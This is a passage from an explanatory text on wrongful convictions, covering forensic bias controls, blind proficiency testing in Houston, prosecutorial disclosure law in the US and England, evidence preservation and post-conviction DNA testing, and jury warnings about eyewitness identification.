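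4. Looking at the smudge again, she now thinks that this ridge ending may be a flaw in the lift, and she notices two more features that resemble the suspect's. The laboratory's rule lets her revise doubtful features but not erase one she was sure of. She logs every change with the time and her reason.
5. She reports the comparison as inconclusive, with the unexplained difference. A second examiner repeats the work without seeing her notes.

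Without these steps, she could have dropped the two features that didn't fit and added the two new ones. Her notes would then have shown 11 features, all corresponding, and a defence lawyer reading them would have found nothing wrong.

Limiting revisions can leave a guilty man's print unmatched, as it would have here if the ridge ending was really a flaw. But the rule does more than make examiners cautious. They revise after seeing the suspect's print, so their revisions will tend to move towards it whether or not he left the smudge. A laboratory can soften the rule by letting examiners change a feature they were sure of in a separate report, as long as the first record goes to both sides.

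### Ordering the rest of the information

Linear sequential unmasking was designed for comparisons, in which a suspect's sample can be hidden from the examiner. A pathologist deciding how someone died often has nothing to compare the body with, but can still learn too much about the case too early. In 2021, Dror and Jeff Kukucka, an American psychologist, published an expanded version for all forensic decisions.

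Under the rules in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, experts should receive only information relevant to their task and should begin with the evidence itself. A pathologist, for example, examines the body before reading any account of the death. The laboratory then ranks the remaining information by how strongly it could bias the expert, how objective it is, and how relevant it is. The expert sees the least biasing, most objective and most relevant items first.

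The criteria can conflict. Suppose police find a man dead at the foot of his stairs, and a neighbour says she heard his son threaten him. The position of the body is relevant and fairly objective, so the pathologist should have it soon after the examination. The threat is highly biasing and doesn't help determine whether a fall or a blow broke the skull. But a neighbour's report that the man had complained of dizziness is also second-hand and likely to sway the pathologist, yet it is medically relevant. The method has no formula for such an item, but it requires the pathologist to write down an opinion before reading it, so that a court can see what the neighbour's report changed.

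Examiners need some context to do their job, and this is the most common objection to keeping the police theory from them. Dror and Hampikian's 17 analysts received the DNA concentration and the machine settings, because nobody can read a DNA mixture properly without them. Someone who knows the whole case also has to choose which of a hundred items from a crime scene are worth testing. A case manager can make that choice and leave the examination to a colleague who doesn't know the reasons for it, which partly answers the objection. The separation is hardest in pathology, where the circumstances are sometimes part of the medical question.

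### Taking the laboratory away from the police

Shielding examiners from the police theory and making their laboratory independent of the police solve different problems. Even a laboratory with its own budget and board can show its fingerprint examiners a suspect's confession, which a laboratory inside a police department could withhold. Independence matters for other pressures, such as an examiner's reliance on the police for promotion or police displeasure when her results clear a suspect.

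In 2009 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences recommended that Congress pay states and cities to take public forensic laboratories out of the control of police and prosecutors. It wanted a new federal agency to distribute the money, but Congress never created one. Houston made the change anyway, after a scandal in its police laboratory. The *Houston Crime Lab Report 2006*, from an outside investigation, described major problems in DNA cases and in blood-typing cases going back to 1980, but found the firearms and toxicology work reliable. In 2014 the Houston Forensic Science Center, a local government corporation with its own board of directors, took over from the police laboratory.

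The new laboratory also adopted the 2009 report's recommendation of blind testing. Accredited laboratories must test their examiners, but the examiners normally know that they are being tested. In Houston, a separate quality division invents crimes, prepares evidence for them and mixes it in with the real cases. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the division's staff wrote with the wrong hand because examiners had noticed that some forms were too neat to be a police officer's. An examiner who spots a fake case gets a coffee-shop gift card, and one who mistakes a real case for a fake pays a dollar.

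By the end of 2018 the laboratory had completed 901 of these samples, all satisfactorily, and examiners had recognised 51 as tests. The Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026) lists about 360 more submitted in 2025.

"Satisfactory" covers more than right answers, because the laboratory also accepts "inconclusive" when the marks are poor. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 fake cases in which examiners judged whether the same gun had fired two bullets or cartridge cases. The examiners never matched items from different guns and never ruled out a pair from the same gun, but they called about four in ten comparisons inconclusive. They did so in 31% of the 386 comparisons where one gun had fired both items, and in 74% of the 143 where two guns had.

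An innocent gun owner would therefore have been cleared only about a quarter of the time. On these figures, an inconclusive result is more than twice as likely when the gun is the wrong one as when it is the right one, although a jury may take it as neutral. The laboratory deliberately chose many pairs of similar guns, so the figures for ordinary casework may be better. There were no false matches in 143 comparisons, but the true rate could still be about 2%, or higher because many of the comparisons came from the same few cases.

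Fingerprint examiners had a similar record. *Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing* (Gardner, Neuman and Kelley, 2021) reports no false matches across 376 prints in 144 fake cases, though examiners did make other kinds of error.

These tests measure accuracy in routine work, but barely measure whether knowing the police theory sways examiners. In the programme's first years, the fake fingerprint cases were all burglaries, car thefts and other non-violent crimes, and each DNA sample came from one person. An examiner could pass every test and still misread a DNA mixture in a rape case after hearing that an accomplice had implicated the suspect. Blind verification comes closer to addressing this problem. The second firearms examiner can't see the first one's conclusion, and in eight of the first 40 such checks the two initially disagreed. Some of those disagreements would probably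 never have surfaced if the second examiner had read the first one's notes, as in an ordinary check.

### Staff, contact and the spread of the methods

Houston's independent laboratory still has daily contact with the police. Most of its requests come from the city's police department, and six of the 11 firearms examiners in the 2022 study had trained in the old police laboratory. The blind tests also depend on police help, since officers lend their names to the fake requests and the department donates drugs and guns that it was going to destroy. Independence from the police also does not prevent examiners from favoring whoever pays them. Dror cites research in which experts reached different conclusions from the same evidence depending on which side had hired them.

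Small laboratories reasonably object that they don't have enough staff for blind testing. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a blind testing programme needs at least two full-time people, and Houston spent about $30,000 on supplies in 2018, almost all of it on blood samples. A laboratory with two fingerprint examiners can't afford that, but each examiner can act as case manager for the other, or the laboratory can ask the police to put case details on a separate page. Even an examiner working alone can mark the smudge before opening the envelope with the suspect's prints, at no cost.

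Nobody seems to have published a count of the laboratories that use these methods. The FBI changed its fingerprint procedure after the Mayfield error so that examiners document the crime-scene print first. The Netherlands Forensic Institute has described how it filters case information for its firearms examiners, and *Science serving justice* mentions a risk-based tool for managing bias that Camilleri and colleagues put into use. These are individual examples, and the 40% figure for criminal histories suggests that many laboratories still pass on far more information than examiners need.

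There is also no evidence that the methods have made real casework more accurate. Laboratories seldom learn who left the print in a real case, and exonerations involving bad forensic evidence come to light too slowly to test a recent reform. Blind samples avoid both problems because the quality division knows the right answer from the start. It could attach a false report of a confession to a random half of them and count how many more matches examiners declare in that half.

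## Access to evidence: disclosure before trial, preservation and DNA testing after it

A jury may never hear about a correct laboratory measurement. Juries in Pennsylvania convicted Subramanyam Vedam in 1983, and again in 1988, of murdering a friend. The prosecution argued that the killer had used a .25-calibre pistol and that Vedam had bought one, though nobody ever found the gun. The FBI had measured the hole in the victim's skull, and its figures suggested that a .25-calibre bullet was too big to have made it. Those figures stayed in the prosecution's file until Vedam's lawyers found them decades later. According to *April 14*, he was exonerated in October 2025 after more than 40 years in prison, and immigration officers immediately detained him.

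Jurors in either trial would not have noticed anything missing, because the story had a killer with a gun of the right size. In Pennington and Hastie's model, jurors lose confidence in a story when they notice a contradiction or when another coherent story competes with it. Leaving the FBI's figures in a file prevented both. Concealment makes a story more coherent by removing evidence that doesn't fit, much as contamination does by adding false support.

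### The American duty

In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), John Brady admitted taking part in a robbery in which a man died, but said that his companion, Charles Boblit, had done the killing. Prosecutors had shown Brady's lawyer several of Boblit's statements, but not the one in which Boblit admitted the killing. The US Supreme Court held that prosecutors violate the constitutional right to due process, or fair procedure, if they withhold evidence that is favourable to the accused and "material either to guilt or to punishment", even if they acted in good faith. The Court later ruled that favourable evidence includes anything that damages a prosecution witness's credibility, such as a promise of leniency.

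*United States v. Bagley* (1985) held that evidence is material only if there is a "reasonable probability" that the result would have been different had the defence received it, meaning a probability large enough to undermine confidence in the verdict. Prosecutors can therefore hide evidence that favours the defendant without violating the Constitution, as long as it is not material.

*Kyles v. Whitley* (1995) shows the test working well. A New Orleans jury had sentenced Curtis Kyles to death for shooting a woman in a supermarket car park. An informant known as Beanie had led police to Kyles, and they found the gun behind his stove and the victim's purse in his rubbish. The defence said Beanie had planted them. The police had not disclosed that Beanie kept changing his story, that he had suggested searching the rubbish, or that one eyewitness had first described a man who looked more like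 Beanie than Kyles.

The Supreme Court ordered a new trial by five votes to four. It held that judges must weigh all the hidden evidence together instead of dismissing it item by item, and that prosecutors must find out what the police know. Later juries could not agree on a verdict, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 1998.

### A test that depends on the prosecutor's own story

The Court in *Kyles* left prosecutors to judge the combined effect of the evidence they hold, because only they know what it is. A prosecutor who believes the case therefore decides which evidence could have undermined it.

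Suppose the file in the night watchman's case includes a statement from a cleaner who saw a different man throw something into the canal. Her statement is five times as likely if the suspect is innocent as if he is guilty. The other evidence puts the odds of guilt at 5 to 1, and the prosecutor thinks the confession multiplies them by 100, making them 500 to 1. The cleaner's statement then cuts them to 100 to 1. The suspect still seems 99% certain to be guilty, so the prosecutor can conclude in good faith that the statement would not have changed the verdict. But if the officer supplied the details about the lamp and the canal, the confession adds nothing, and the cleaner's statement reduces the odds from 5 to 1 to even.

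The *Bagley* test is harder to apply before trial. It was written for judges reviewing a finished trial, but a prosecutor has to predict a document's effect, usually without knowing what the defence will argue.

Judges can go wrong in a similar way. In *Turner v. United States* (2017), several men had gone to prison for killing Catherine Fuller in a Washington alley in 1984. Witnesses, including two who had pleaded guilty, described a group attack. Prosecutors had not disclosed that people had seen another man, who had robbed women in the area, near her body. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to two, that the undisclosed evidence was not material, because a jury would have had to believe that nearly all the witnesses to a group attack were wrong.

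Justice Kagan argued in dissent that the evidence would have changed the trial. Each defendant had accepted that a group attacked Fuller but denied being part of it. With the withheld evidence, they could have together told a different story. The majority's reasoning is sound if the witnesses were independent. Some later withdrew their accounts and said that the police had pressured them, although a judge did not believe the retractions.

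Professional rules in the United States generally require prosecutors to disclose exculpatory evidence whether or not it is material. Gross, Possley, Roll and colleagues (2021) used this broader standard in *Government Misconduct and Convicting the Innocent*, a study of the first 2,400 cases in the National Registry of Exonerations. They wrote that they could not have consistently classified evidence by materiality even if they had tried.

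### The English scheme

English disclosure law also developed in response to concealment. In 1992 the Court of Appeal quashed Judith Ward's convictions for IRA bombings after it emerged that government scientists, among others, had withheld evidence. The court described a very broad duty of disclosure, which police chiefs thought unworkable, and Parliament replaced it with the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996.

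Under the Act and its code, police must follow all reasonable lines of inquiry, including those that point away from the suspect, and keep whatever may be relevant. A disclosure officer, often one of the detectives on the case, lists any of this material that the prosecution does not plan to use. The prosecutor reads the list and must disclose anything that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining the prosecution or assisting the defence. In the Crown Court, which tries serious cases, the defendant then sets out the defence in writing, and the prosecutor checks again for anything to disclose. A defendant who still thinks something should have been disclosed can ask the judge to order it.

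The original Act required initial disclosure only of material that, "in the prosecutor's opinion", might undermine the prosecution's case. Parliament removed the quoted words in 2003. The present test is better than *Bagley*'s because a prosecutor can apply it before trial without predicting the verdict. But the prosecutor still relies on the disclosure officer's list, and has little reason to ask for more if the officer writes "phone download, nothing relevant".

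Days into the 2017 trial of Liam Allan, a student charged with multiple rapes, a new prosecuting barrister asked for the download of the complainant's phone. It held about 40,000 messages, some of which showed her pressing Allan for casual sex, and the prosecution collapsed.

That July, the police and prosecution inspectorates had reported that police lists were routinely poor. An Attorney General's review followed in 2018, and guidelines from 2020 named types of document that prosecutors should presume they must disclose, including emergency calls and witnesses' earlier accounts. In 2025 Jonathan Fisher, a barrister whom the government had asked to review disclosure, recommended keeping the legal test. He rejected giving the defence the whole file and called for better training, earlier involvement by judges in large cases and clearer rules for searching digital records.

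These safeguards can fail when the investigator has a strong interest in the outcome. The Law Commission's *Criminal Appeals*, a 2025 consultation summary from the body that advises on law reform in England and Wales, describes how the Post Office and others prosecuted hundreds of branch managers and staff between 1999 and 2015 over shortfalls shown by the Horizon accounting system. The Post Office was the supposed victim, the investigator and often the prosecutor, and it held records of the system's faults. Defendants who blamed the computer had no way to prove it without those records. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute.

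### How often concealment appears among exonerations

Official misconduct includes planting drugs, threatening witnesses and lying in court as well as hiding evidence, so the figure for it overstates how often officials hid evidence. The table lists official misconduct and hidden evidence separately, with a third category for comparison. The 2024 figures are from the National Registry of Exonerations, and the 2025 figures are from its next report, as quoted by Levy (2026), in *April 29; National Registry*.

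| | First 2,400 exonerations | Exonerations in 2024 | Exonerations in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any official misconduct | 54% | 71% (104 of 147) | 72% (70 of 97) |
| Failure to disclose exculpatory evidence | 44% | 65% (95) | 57% (55) |
| Perjury by officials | 13% | 27% (39) | 31% (30) |

Many cases involve several kinds of misconduct, so the rows overlap. The full text of the 2,400-case study, which a Registry researcher submitted to a Florida court with the *Declaration of Jessica Weinstock-Paredes* (2023), breaks down the 44% figure for concealed evidence. Prosecutors hid evidence in 73% of the concealment cases and police did in 33%, usually, as far as the Registry could tell, without the prosecutor's knowledge. The hidden evidence most often would have undermined a prosecution witness's credibility. Officials concealed a reward for testifying in 21% of all exonerations, a witness's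 contradictory statement in 14%, and evidence of another suspect in 12%.

In 26% of all exonerations, officials hid evidence of other misconduct. For example, the Registry counts an officer who plants drugs and keeps quiet about it as having failed to disclose exculpatory evidence, but no disclosure rule would have made him confess. In about another 18% of exonerations, officials hid only other kinds of evidence. Disclosure rules can help in more cases than that, because officials in some of the 26% also hid other kinds of evidence.

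Hidden evidence is a ground for overturning a conviction, so cases that involve it are more likely to end in exoneration. Concealment may therefore be less common among undiscovered wrongful convictions. The increase since the first 2,400 cases may also have more to do with which cases lawyers are now winning, because murder cases have the highest concealment rate, at 61%, and made up over half of the 2024 exonerations. Many of the convictions are also old, and people exonerated in 2024 had lost an average of 13.5 years to wrongful imprisonment.

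Counts of misconduct also depend heavily on the definition and the type of case. *Prosecutors, Police, and Preservation of Evidence*, a law-book chapter, cites an Innocence Project count that found government misconduct in only 54 of 358 DNA exonerations up to August 2018, about 15%. DNA can clear a prisoner without anyone searching the prosecution's file, so some of those files probably hold evidence that nobody has looked for. The Innocence Project's *Official Misconduct* points out that prosecutors often control the records needed to investigate their conduct.

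### Open files, court orders and penalties

Opening the whole file to the defence lets someone who is looking for flaws, rather than the prosecutor, decide which evidence matters. North Carolina did this by statute in 2004, after the case of Alan Gell. A jury had sentenced him to death for a murder, but prosecutors had withheld statements from people who saw the victim alive at a time when Gell could not have killed him. The law also covers police files, which matters because the police often hold the evidence.

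The law was soon tested in 2006, when a prosecutor in Durham charged three members of Duke University's lacrosse team with rape. A private laboratory had found DNA from several other men on the accuser's body and clothing, and none from the players, but its report left out the other men's DNA. A judge ordered that the defence be given the raw data, and a defence lawyer taught himself enough about DNA analysis to find the omission in nearly 2,000 pages. The state's attorney general declared the players innocent. Most defendants don't have a lawyer who can spend days reading laboratory data.

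Texas passed the Michael Morton Act in 2013, named after a man sentenced to life in prison in 1987 for murdering his wife. The prosecutor, Ken Anderson, did not disclose that Morton's three-year-old son had described somebody else committing the murder. DNA eventually pointed to another man, who had killed a second woman in 1988. Gross and colleagues' best guess is that Anderson thought Morton was guilty, paid little attention to contrary evidence and hid it out of habit.

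The Act requires Texas prosecutors to open most of their file on request, and to disclose exculpatory evidence without a request, even after the trial. Before a defendant pleads guilty, both sides must also list what the prosecution has disclosed. In 2021 the state's highest criminal court held that "material" in the Act means relevant to the case, so the duty to open the file does not depend on the prediction that *Bagley* requires.

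The Supreme Court held in 2002 that prosecutors need not disclose evidence that discredits their witnesses before a defendant pleads guilty, so rules that require disclosure before a plea are important. Sandra Hemme, whom the Registry lists among the exonerations of 2024, pleaded guilty to a Missouri murder after a false confession, without knowing that prosecutors had exculpatory evidence. She served more than 43 years.

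In a 2016 study, Jenia Turner and Allison Redlich surveyed lawyers in North Carolina, which has open-file disclosure, and Virginia, which then had much more restrictive rules. North Carolina's lawyers reported fuller disclosure before pleas, and many prosecutors there thought the system worked well. In a 2017 study of court records in North Carolina and Texas, Ben Grunwald found little sign that open-file reforms changed case outcomes on average, and argued that the benefit depends on whether defence lawyers have time to use the files. But an average could hide a benefit to innocent defendants. If 2% of defendants are innocent and open files save a quarter of them from conviction, the overall conviction rate falls by only half a percentage point.

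Prosecutors' main objection is that defendants may use the files to threaten witnesses or to invent a defence that fits the evidence. Open-file laws usually let a judge withhold a witness's address or a sensitive document. Invented defences are harder to prevent, and they are a real drawback of disclosure, since a guilty defendant who knows exactly what the police found can make up a story that explains all of it.

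Court orders mainly make it easier to punish concealment. Since 2020, US federal judges have had to order prosecutors at the start of each case to meet their *Brady* duties, so a prosecutor who hides evidence also disobeys a judge. Anderson spent less than ten days in jail for contempt of court because he had told Morton's trial judge that he had no favourable evidence.

Other penalties are rare. The Registry's study found that prosecutors were disciplined in 4% of the exonerations in which they had committed misconduct, compared with 19% for police and 47% for forensic analysts. Civil lawsuits seldom help either, and individual prosecutors are immune from suits over how they conduct a trial. John Thompson spent 14 years on death row in Louisiana after prosecutors hid a blood test that cleared him of a related robbery. A jury awarded him $14 million, but the Supreme Court overturned the award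 in 2011 because he had not proved that the office was deliberately indifferent to the need to train its staff.

### Keeping evidence after the trial

In 1983 a man abducted and molested a ten-year-old boy in Arizona. Police kept the boy's clothing but did not refrigerate it, which ruined the semen stains. The boy identified Larry Youngblood, and a jury convicted him. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), the Supreme Court held that failing to preserve evidence that might have helped a defendant does not violate due process unless the police acted in bad faith. In 2000, a newer DNA test on a surviving swab cleared Youngblood, and the DNA later led to another man.

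A prosecutor who withholds evidence can violate *Brady* even in good faith, but under *Youngblood* the loss of potentially useful evidence violates due process only if the police acted in bad faith. The Court reasoned that nobody can say what lost evidence would have shown. That is true, but the rule leaves the careless loss of evidence unpunished, and a defendant can hardly ever prove more than carelessness. Congress has since required federal agencies to keep biological evidence while a convicted person is in prison, with some exceptions, and many states have their own rules.

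In England and Wales, police must keep relevant evidence until the convicted person leaves custody, or for six months after conviction if there was no custodial sentence. Prisoners are usually released well before their sentences end, so police can destroy the evidence while a sentence is still running. Andrew Malkinson's exoneration depended on samples that survived by luck after police had lost or destroyed the exhibits themselves. The Law Commission provisionally proposed keeping evidence for at least the full sentence and making its unauthorised destruction a specific crime. It also asked whether a national archive, rather than the police, should store forensic evidence.

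English prisoners have weaker rights to see evidence than defendants awaiting trial. The UK Supreme Court held in *Nunn* (2014) that fairness does not require the same level of disclosure after conviction. Lawyers told the Law Commission that police forces misread the ruling as a reason to refuse almost all disclosure.

### Who can get a DNA test

The federal Innocence Protection Act of 2004 lets federal prisoners ask a court for DNA testing. The applicant must swear that he is innocent, and the evidence must still exist, with records showing that nobody has tampered with it. It must not have been tested before, unless a newer method is available. If he went to trial, the identity of the culprit must have been in dispute. The results must be able to raise a reasonable probability that he did not commit the crime. A prisoner whom the test implicates can lose time off for good behaviour or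 face prosecution for lying.

Most American prisoners are in state systems, and every state now has a DNA testing law. Some of these laws exclude people who pleaded guilty or cover only certain crimes. Courts commonly refuse testing because the applicant could have asked for it before trial, too much time has passed, or the other evidence is so strong that a favourable result would not matter. The last reason has the same problem as the materiality test. If the other evidence is a contaminated confession, the court is relying on an error to refuse the test that could expose it.

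The Supreme Court has left most of these choices to the states. An Alaska jury convicted William Osborne of kidnapping and sexual assault after he matched on a crude DNA test that about one in six Black people would have matched. His lawyer had decided against a more precise test for fear that it would incriminate him. Osborne later offered to pay for modern testing, although he had also confessed to a parole board. In *District Attorney's Office v. Osborne* (2009), the Court ruled 5–4 that the Constitution gives convicted people no general right to test the state's evidence.

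Prisoners can still challenge a state's testing procedure as unfair, and *Gutierrez v. Saenz* (2025) concerned who may bring that challenge. Texas sentenced Ruben Gutierrez to death for his part in the 1998 robbery and killing of Escolastica Harrison. He wanted to test hair, blood and fingernail scrapings to show that he had not been in her home when she died. Texas courts refused, partly because state law allows tests that could undo a conviction but not tests that could only show that a prisoner doesn't deserve a death sentence. The Supreme Court did not order testing, but it held by six votes to three that Gutierrez could sue, even though the prosecutor said he would refuse the test whatever a federal court declared.

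A favourable DNA result doesn't always free the prisoner. Juan Rivera had confessed to murdering an 11-year-old girl in Illinois, but in 2005 DNA showed that the semen in her body was not his. Prosecutors told a new jury in 2009 that the girl might have had sex with somebody else earlier, and the jury convicted him again. An appeal court threw out the conviction in 2011. As with the false claim that blood types change, the prosecution adjusted its story to fit the evidence.

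### What searches in North Carolina found

Officials often say that old evidence no longer exists. The North Carolina Innocence Inquiry Commission, a state agency that investigates prisoners' claims of innocence, has received more than $4 million in federal grants since 2010 for cases in which DNA might matter. In 30 cases, it has found evidence or case files that other agencies had concluded were lost or destroyed. In some of those cases, a court had ordered the earlier search and formally found that the evidence was missing. The commission reports that 80% of its exonerations came from cases of this kind.

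These are the commission's own figures, and the 30 cases include some in which it found only paper files. The commission doesn't say how many of its searches found nothing, so the figures can't show how often evidence reported as destroyed still exists. They do show that a clerk's or an officer's word is a poor reason to close a case, because a search by someone with legal powers and time to look sometimes succeeds where a court-ordered one has failed.

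DNA tests under the grants supported the conviction in 16 cases, while the commission's work under them helped to clear 12 people. These figures don't give a success rate for testing, because some of the 12 were released as a result of investigation, not a DNA result. The 16 cases show that testing does not simply favour whoever asks for it, as one would expect of a procedure that helps to separate the guilty from the innocent. Prosecutors who fear that many guilty people will apply are right that some will, but a test that confirms guilt also strengthens the verdict.

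### Crimes that DNA cannot settle

DNA can prove innocence only if the culprit left cells, somebody collected and kept them, and their presence shows who committed the crime. Rape by a stranger often meets all these conditions, but a shooting from across a street usually leaves none of the gunman's cells. In a rape trial about consent, as in PK's case in Scotland, the accused accepts that the DNA is his. Finding a burglar's DNA in a house he used to visit also proves little.

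Testing is even less likely to help if no crime took place, because there is no culprit to find. In 2024, 51 of the 147 American exonerations were in such cases, and in 2025, 31 of 97. Some cases involved accidents that investigators mistook for murders, and others involved drugs that police had planted. The Innocence Project's 358 DNA exonerations equal about a seventh of the Registry's first 2,400 cases, although the two organisations count differently and their periods don't quite match.

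Other prisoners need documents more than DNA tests. Only 13% of the Registry's concealment cases involved physical objects, and much of the rest involved information such as a deal with a witness or an earlier statement. A lawyer who finds such information years later has to show what trial evidence it would have contradicted, which is difficult without a record of what the witnesses said. The Law Commission has provisionally proposed keeping trial recordings and transcripts for at least the length of the prison sentence.

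## Warning jurors about unreliable evidence

A defence lawyer who has the prosecution's file can tell the jury what is wrong with a witness, but jurors may discount this because finding fault is the lawyer's job. In a cautionary instruction, the judge tells jurors that a certain kind of evidence has misled courts before, explains why, and asks them to take care with it. English lawyers call this a direction. The judge usually gives it after the last witness, shortly before the jury deliberates. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Crown Court Compendium Part I* (2024), a handbook for judges, notes that written directions have become the norm, so jurors no longer have to rely on their memory of a speech.

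### The English warning about identification

In 1976 a committee under Lord Devlin reported on wrongful convictions in England that had rested on mistaken eyewitnesses. It concluded that relying on eyewitness identification carries a special risk, because an honest witness can be certain and still be wrong. The Court of Appeal responded that year in *R v Turnbull*, which still sets out what a judge must do when the prosecution depends wholly or substantially on an identification that the defence says is mistaken.

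1. The judge warns jurors of a special need for caution before they convict on the identification, and gives the reason: a mistaken witness can be convincing, and several witnesses can all be mistaken.
2. The judge asks them to examine how the witness came to see the culprit, including the distance, the light, the length of the sighting, whether the witness already knew the person, and how well the first description fits the defendant.
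3. The judge points out the specific weaknesses in the identification.
4. The judge assesses its quality. If it is good, the jury may convict on it alone. If it is poor, the judge must stop the case and direct an acquittal, unless other evidence supports the identification.
5. If the case continues, the judge tells jurors which evidence can support the identification and which can't.

*Directions on identification evidence*, from the Hong Kong legal information service CLIC, repeats *Turnbull*'s examples of poor-quality identification evidence: a fleeting glance, or an observation made in difficult conditions.

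Devlin's committee had wanted judges normally to tell jurors that it is unsafe to convict on eyewitness evidence alone, which is closer to a corroboration rule. The court focused instead on the quality of the identification. One witness who talked to the culprit for ten minutes in daylight can therefore be enough to convict, while two who glimpsed him from a passing car may not be.

Later rulings made the third step more demanding. Under *Regina v Fergus* (1993), a judge must present the weaknesses together so that jurors can appreciate their combined effect, and can't simply refer jurors to the defence lawyer's speech. *Recent Court of Appeal Decision Clarifies the Law* (2024), from the barristers' chambers 33 Bedford Row, quotes a 2007 ruling that the judge must also explain why each weakness matters.

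Sam Hallam's case shows how these protections can fail. In 2005 a jury convicted him of a murder committed during a fight among a large group of youths. The evidence came mostly from eyewitnesses, and his alibi proved wrong. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2012. *Evaluating witness testimony* (Helm, 2021) points out that the court said the identification evidence "was never very satisfactory", yet the trial judge had let the jury decide. A false alibi can seem to support a weak identification, but an innocent person may also misremember where he was on a given evening.

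### The end of compulsory corroboration warnings

English judges once had to warn jurors that it was dangerous to convict on the uncorroborated word of an accomplice testifying for the prosecution or of the complainant in a sexual case, although the jury could still do so. The judge then had to explain what the law counted as corroboration and which evidence qualified, and a mistake in that explanation could lead to the conviction being overturned on appeal. The judge gave the same warning about a careful, truthful complainant as about one who had plainly lied, so it could not help jurors tell them apart.

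The Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 abolished judges' duty to warn jurors about relying on the uncorroborated evidence of accomplices and of complainants in sexual cases. In *R v Makanjuola* (1995), the Court of Appeal held that the judge now decides whether to warn and how strongly. A warning requires some evidence that the particular witness may be unreliable, and being an accomplice or a complainant is not enough. If the witness has lied before or bears the defendant a grudge, the judge may suggest that jurors look for supporting evidence before relying on the testimony. *Turnbull* warnings about identification evidence remained compulsory.

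A judge who uses this discretion well warns jurors only about doubtful witnesses. But the safeguard works only if the judge notices the reason for doubt, and appeal courts seldom overrule a judge who decided not to warn.

### American instructions, short and long

In Washington, D.C., a man said that Melvin Telfaire had taken ten dollars from him in a poorly lit hotel corridor. The man gave the police no description, but he picked out Telfaire in the lobby when he returned with two officers. The trial judge gave no special warning about identification. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the conviction in *United States of America v. Melvin Telfaire* (1972) because the judge's other instructions had made jurors concentrate on identity. But it attached a model instruction and told trial judges that they would run a risk by not using it.

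In the *Telfaire* instruction, which takes a few minutes, the judge reminds jurors that the prosecution must prove identity beyond a reasonable doubt and that an identification expresses the witness's belief or impression. The judge also tells them to consider whether the witness had a good chance to see the culprit, whether the identification came from the witness's own memory, and whether the witness ever failed to pick out the defendant. Chief Judge Bazelon also wanted jurors to hear that many people find it harder to identify someone of another race, which later research has confirmed. Judge Leventhal thought there was too little data to put this in a standard instruction.

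Other federal courts followed to varying degrees. In *United States v. Greene*, the Fourth Circuit noted that it generally requires such an instruction when eyewitness identification is the only evidence against the defendant. It still upheld Greene's conviction, even though the trial judge had not given the instruction, which the defence hadn't requested. The Ninth Circuit's *Eyewitness Identification*, a model instruction with commentary, lets the trial judge decide whether to give one.

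New Jersey went much further in a case that arose from a fatal shooting in a Camden apartment in 2003. A witness picked Larry Henderson out of a photo lineup in which the police had not followed the state's own guidelines. In *State v. Larry R. Henderson* (2011), the New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously held that the existing legal test did too little to deter police misconduct and overestimated jurors' ability to judge identifications. The court required a fuller pretrial hearing whenever the defence can show some evidence of suggestion, and it ordered new jury instructions, which took effect in 2012.

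The judge now tells jurors that memory is not like a video recording, and goes through the factors that apply to the case. Some concern the crime, such as stress, distance, lighting and the presence of a weapon. Others concern the police procedure, such as the number of fillers and whether the officer knew who the suspect was. The instruction is less up to date on confidence, because judges still tell jurors that a witness's confidence is "generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy". The lineup research described earlier found that confidence is quite informative at a first, properly run test and much less so by the time of the trial.

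### Testing whether a warning helps

A warning is useful if jurors still believe strong evidence but become more doubtful of weak evidence. Psychologists call this effect sensitivity. If the warning makes jurors doubt both kinds of evidence, psychologists call the effect scepticism.

Early tests of the *Telfaire* instruction were discouraging. The psychologist Edith Greene showed people a videotaped trial with either a strong or a weak identification. The instruction cut guilty verdicts from 41% to 7% when the identification was strong. When the identification was weak, only 3% voted guilty with or without the instruction. Other researchers found that the instruction had no effect.

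Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015), in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, tested the longer instruction. They recruited 335 adults online to watch a roughly 35-minute video of a fictional trial for the murder of a petrol station cashier. The case depended on one eyewitness. In the strong version of the case, the officer running her lineup didn't know who the suspect was, showed her eight photographs and told her the culprit might not be among them. In the weak version, he knew who the suspect was, showed her five photographs, gave no such warning and confirmed her choice afterwards. Half the participants heard New Jersey's instruction, and the rest heard a much less detailed one based on Florida's.

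With the Florida instruction, 26% of participants convicted on the strong identification and 23% on the weak one. With the New Jersey instruction, 12% convicted on the strong identification and 9% on the weak one. The New Jersey instruction cut convictions by more than half, but the gap between strong and weak evidence was three percentage points with both instructions.

The fall in convictions is well established, but it is less certain that judgment did not improve. Each of the four groups had about 84 people, so the instruction could have widened or narrowed the gap by as much as 16 points without the experiment clearly showing it. Participants also hardly distinguished the two lineups even under the Florida instruction, although the researchers had made the lineups as different as they could.

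Papailiou and his co-authors suggested several reasons for the result. The judge tells jurors, for example, that high stress impairs memory, but not how much stress counts as high. The New Jersey instruction also took 15 minutes to read, compared with five for Florida's, and that is a much larger share of a short mock trial than of a real one. Jurors may also have taken the judge's long discussion of eyewitnesses' failings as a hint not to believe this one.

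Later studies mostly agree that the original New Jersey instruction doesn't improve judgment, but they disagree about whether it reduces convictions. *Henderson Instructions* (Dillon, Jones and colleagues, 2017) found that it made 468 mock jurors more sceptical of the identification without changing their verdicts. In *Comparing the effectiveness of Henderson instructions and expert testimony* (Jones, Bergold and colleagues, 2017), 452 people were more likely to convict when the police had run the lineup well, even without instructions, and no version of the instruction changed their verdicts. *Improving juror sensitivity to specific eyewitness factors* (Jones, Bergold and Penrod, 2020) varied eight factors one at a time. Instructions helped only when the researchers combined several factors to make the identification extremely good or extremely bad, and jurors need the least help judging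 those identifications.

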